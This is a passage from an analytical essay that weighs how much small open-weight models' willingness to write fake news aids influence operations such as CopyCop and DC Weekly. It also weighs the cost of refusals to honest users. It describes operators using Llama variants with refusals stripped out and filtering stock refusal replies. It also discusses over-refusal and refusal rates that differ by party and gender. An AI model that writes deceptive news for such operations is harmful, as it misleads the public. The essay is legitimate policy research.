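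The better classifier, based on a compact language model called DistilBERT, was right 54% to 64% of the time when the repetitive Gemma models are left out, compared with 50% for guessing. It rated 62% of the supposedly believable headlines as low quality. The second classifier's results are inconsistent, with accuracy below 50% for every model but published totals that imply 55% overall.

McCutcheon and Brogly infer from the classifiers' low accuracy that the headlines don't closely resemble human writing and that software could therefore identify them. The low accuracy doesn't establish this, because the study didn't test the classifiers on fake headlines written by people given the same request, and they might have done just as badly on those. The study also had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether anyone would believe the headlines.

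### What influence operations have used

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is the clearest case of an operation that probably runs a small open-weight model itself. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, counts at least 300 sites set up that year and says the network is likely using one of two "uncensored" variants of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

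The evidence that CopyCop hosts its own model is strong. John Mark Dougan, who very likely operates the sites, said so in an interview, and the footage shows a script that calls a program for running models locally. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, Russian military intelligence helped pay for an AI server at a Moscow organisation tied to the network. The organisation built the server to avoid foreign web hosts that would block its work. This supports the argument that operators value access to a model that nobody can cut off.

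The evidence about which model was used is weaker. Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama, and one article accidentally included a statement that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future loosely matched this to an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a cut-off of March 2023, then picked the two most popular uncensored variants.

If Recorded Future is right, CopyCop used a copy of Meta's model from which someone had already removed the refusals, so better refusals in the original release would probably have made little difference. Only tamper resistance would have helped, and no current method provides it.

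CopyCop also used the model mostly to rewrite real articles rather than to fabricate news. The rewrites make a fake newspaper look active. Of the 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished such material. The prominent false stories relied on forged documents, deepfake videos and supposed whistleblowers. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) says people probably wrote the targeted articles on some earlier sites. A policy that allows slanted rewrites of true reports would allow much of CopyCop's output.

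The division isn't perfect. One false "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack ended with a model's note about its rewrite, so a model had at least edited the story. The model may have had no way to detect that the text it received was false. The U.S. Treasury also says the Moscow organisation used AI to create disinformation quickly, so that many sites would appear to confirm the same story.

DC Weekly, a related Russian site posing as an American news outlet, allows a rare comparison of a propaganda outlet before and after it adopted AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, it copied stories from other outlets almost word for word. It then began rewriting them with an AI model. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busier period before the change, and it covered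 a wider range of subjects.

In a survey of 880 Americans, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, and readers found the site equally credible. The outlet could therefore publish more without losing quality, but Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed when it adopted AI. They didn't measure whether the extra articles reached more people. The site had already been copying text for free, which supports sceptics who doubt that a model adds much.

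DC Weekly also weakens the idea that operators need a small model, since one of its articles accidentally listed OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author. Its methods closely match CopyCop's, so the two cases may not be independent evidence.

Distribution seems to have mattered more than the supply of text. In June 2024 CopyCop's new AI-generated articles got little or no amplification on social media. Its targeted stories now regularly spread across several platforms, largely because pro-Russian influencers share them. DC Weekly helped spread a story about yachts that Ukraine's president had supposedly bought, and the story reached members of the US Congress.

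Another operation suggests that a less restricted model can replace a commercial one. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to posts about US elections. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reports that the operators started with ChatGPT and switched in June to a model with fewer restrictions. Engagement was low, and Linvill thought the posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters. The operators had already launched with ChatGPT, so it's unclear how much they gained from switching.

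The known cases probably overstate how often operators choose commercial models. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes an operation whose Chinese operators had ChatGPT write a long article about an invented backlash against a Taiwanese game. OpenAI could report on the operation because it can see what its users ask for. Nobody would have had such records if the operators had used a model on a laptop.

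A small model that sometimes refuses could expose an automated campaign if its operator is careless. *Hey, fellow humans!* (Thomas, 2023) describes a ChatGPT-run campaign on X in which an account posted the model's refusal as a reply. However, an operator can easily filter out stock refusal phrases.

Deception may also be a smaller part of the demand than developers fear. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study with the same title as Wack and colleagues' paper, found that Indian creators mainly used AI to persuade and often made its use obvious to reduce legal risks.

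### What stricter refusal costs honest users

More refusals would also fall on people with good reasons to ask. A developer can compare the costs and benefits with a simple inequality. Stricter training is worthwhile if

B × b × s × H > L × l × C

B is the number of requests from people who intend to deceive, and b is the increase in the share of those requests that the model refuses. s is the share of the people refused who give up, and H is the average harm a text would have done. L is the number of legitimate requests, l is the increase in the share of those refused, and C is the average harm done by refusing one.

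Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for news-like text, 100 of them from people who want to deceive. Safety fine-tuning raises the refusal rate from 30% to 90% for the deceivers and from 5% to 10% for everyone else. The model then refuses 60 more deceivers and 495 more honest users. If nine in ten of those 60 deceivers get the text elsewhere, the fine-tuning stops only six. It would then do more good than harm only if each text it prevented would have done more than 80 times as much harm as refusing an honest user.

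These numbers are invented, but they show why a story's subject matters. A realistic report that a named bank has run out of cash could easily meet that threshold, while a false story about quarrels in a rugby team probably wouldn't. This favours training on a few dangerous kinds of story, along with harmless near-matches, over a ban on all false news.

Honest users can switch models too, which lowers C. But some have good reasons to choose a small local model. A journalist may not want to send confidential documents to a company, and a school may have no budget for a commercial service. For researchers who build fake-news detectors, a model that refuses only some subjects can be worse than one that refuses the whole task, because the training data will lack those subjects and the detector may later miss fake news about them.

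Refusal rates can also vary with the politics and gender of the people involved. Williams and colleagues sent 2,200 malicious election prompts to 13 models. Only three models refused more than 10% of the prompts in either of two sets. Those three refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the prompt was about a Labour politician rather than a Conservative, or a woman rather than a man. A developer who adds refusals about politicians should therefore compare refusal rates across parties, or the model may appear partisan.

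A model can refuse malicious requests without refusing harmless ones. Williams and colleagues suggest otherwise in their abstract, but they report in their results that Gemini 1.0 Pro, one of the three models, answered the safe election questions. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma refused some of them. This is only one comparison with 50 safe questions, though it fits the other evidence that small models have more trouble telling malicious requests from harmless ones.

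### What each side would have to show

People who think a small model's compliance matters would have to show that it gives someone a capability they would otherwise lack. None of the field cases above shows this. CopyCop probably used a model without refusals, DC Weekly used a commercial model, and the network on X had used both ChatGPT and a less restricted model. A convincing case would involve people who relied on a developer's original release, had no practical alternative, and reached readers with the false stories it wrote. Hanks, in The Debrief, quotes Goldstein's warning that nobody should assume a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

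Sceptics would have to show that users who are refused go elsewhere. That is plausible for a state-funded operation but may be false for a teenager with a grudge or a small-time fraudster. Sceptics also can't rely heavily on the lack of known cases, because running a model privately leaves no records at a company, and a careful operator leaves no traces in the text.

A randomised experiment could test more directly how much a small model's compliance adds. Researchers could ask people without technical training to produce as many believable false local reports as they could in an afternoon. One group would get a small model that complies, a second would get the same model trained to refuse, and a third would work without a model. The second and third groups could use anything else they found online. If all three groups produced similar numbers of reports, and readers believed them equally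 often, compliance would add little. The researchers would have to keep the reports private and tell readers afterwards that the reports were false.

Such an experiment wouldn't settle the dispute over distribution. One person can do damage by posting a false polling date in a neighbourhood chat. They don't need a bot farm to do this, but they don't need a model to write the message either. A model helps more when someone wants a different convincing version for each of 500 towns, but that person then needs access to 500 local groups. To show that easily generated text matters in such cases, researchers would have to find campaigns whose audience grew after their output did. Wack and colleagues' comparison could be extended this way with records of visits and shares.
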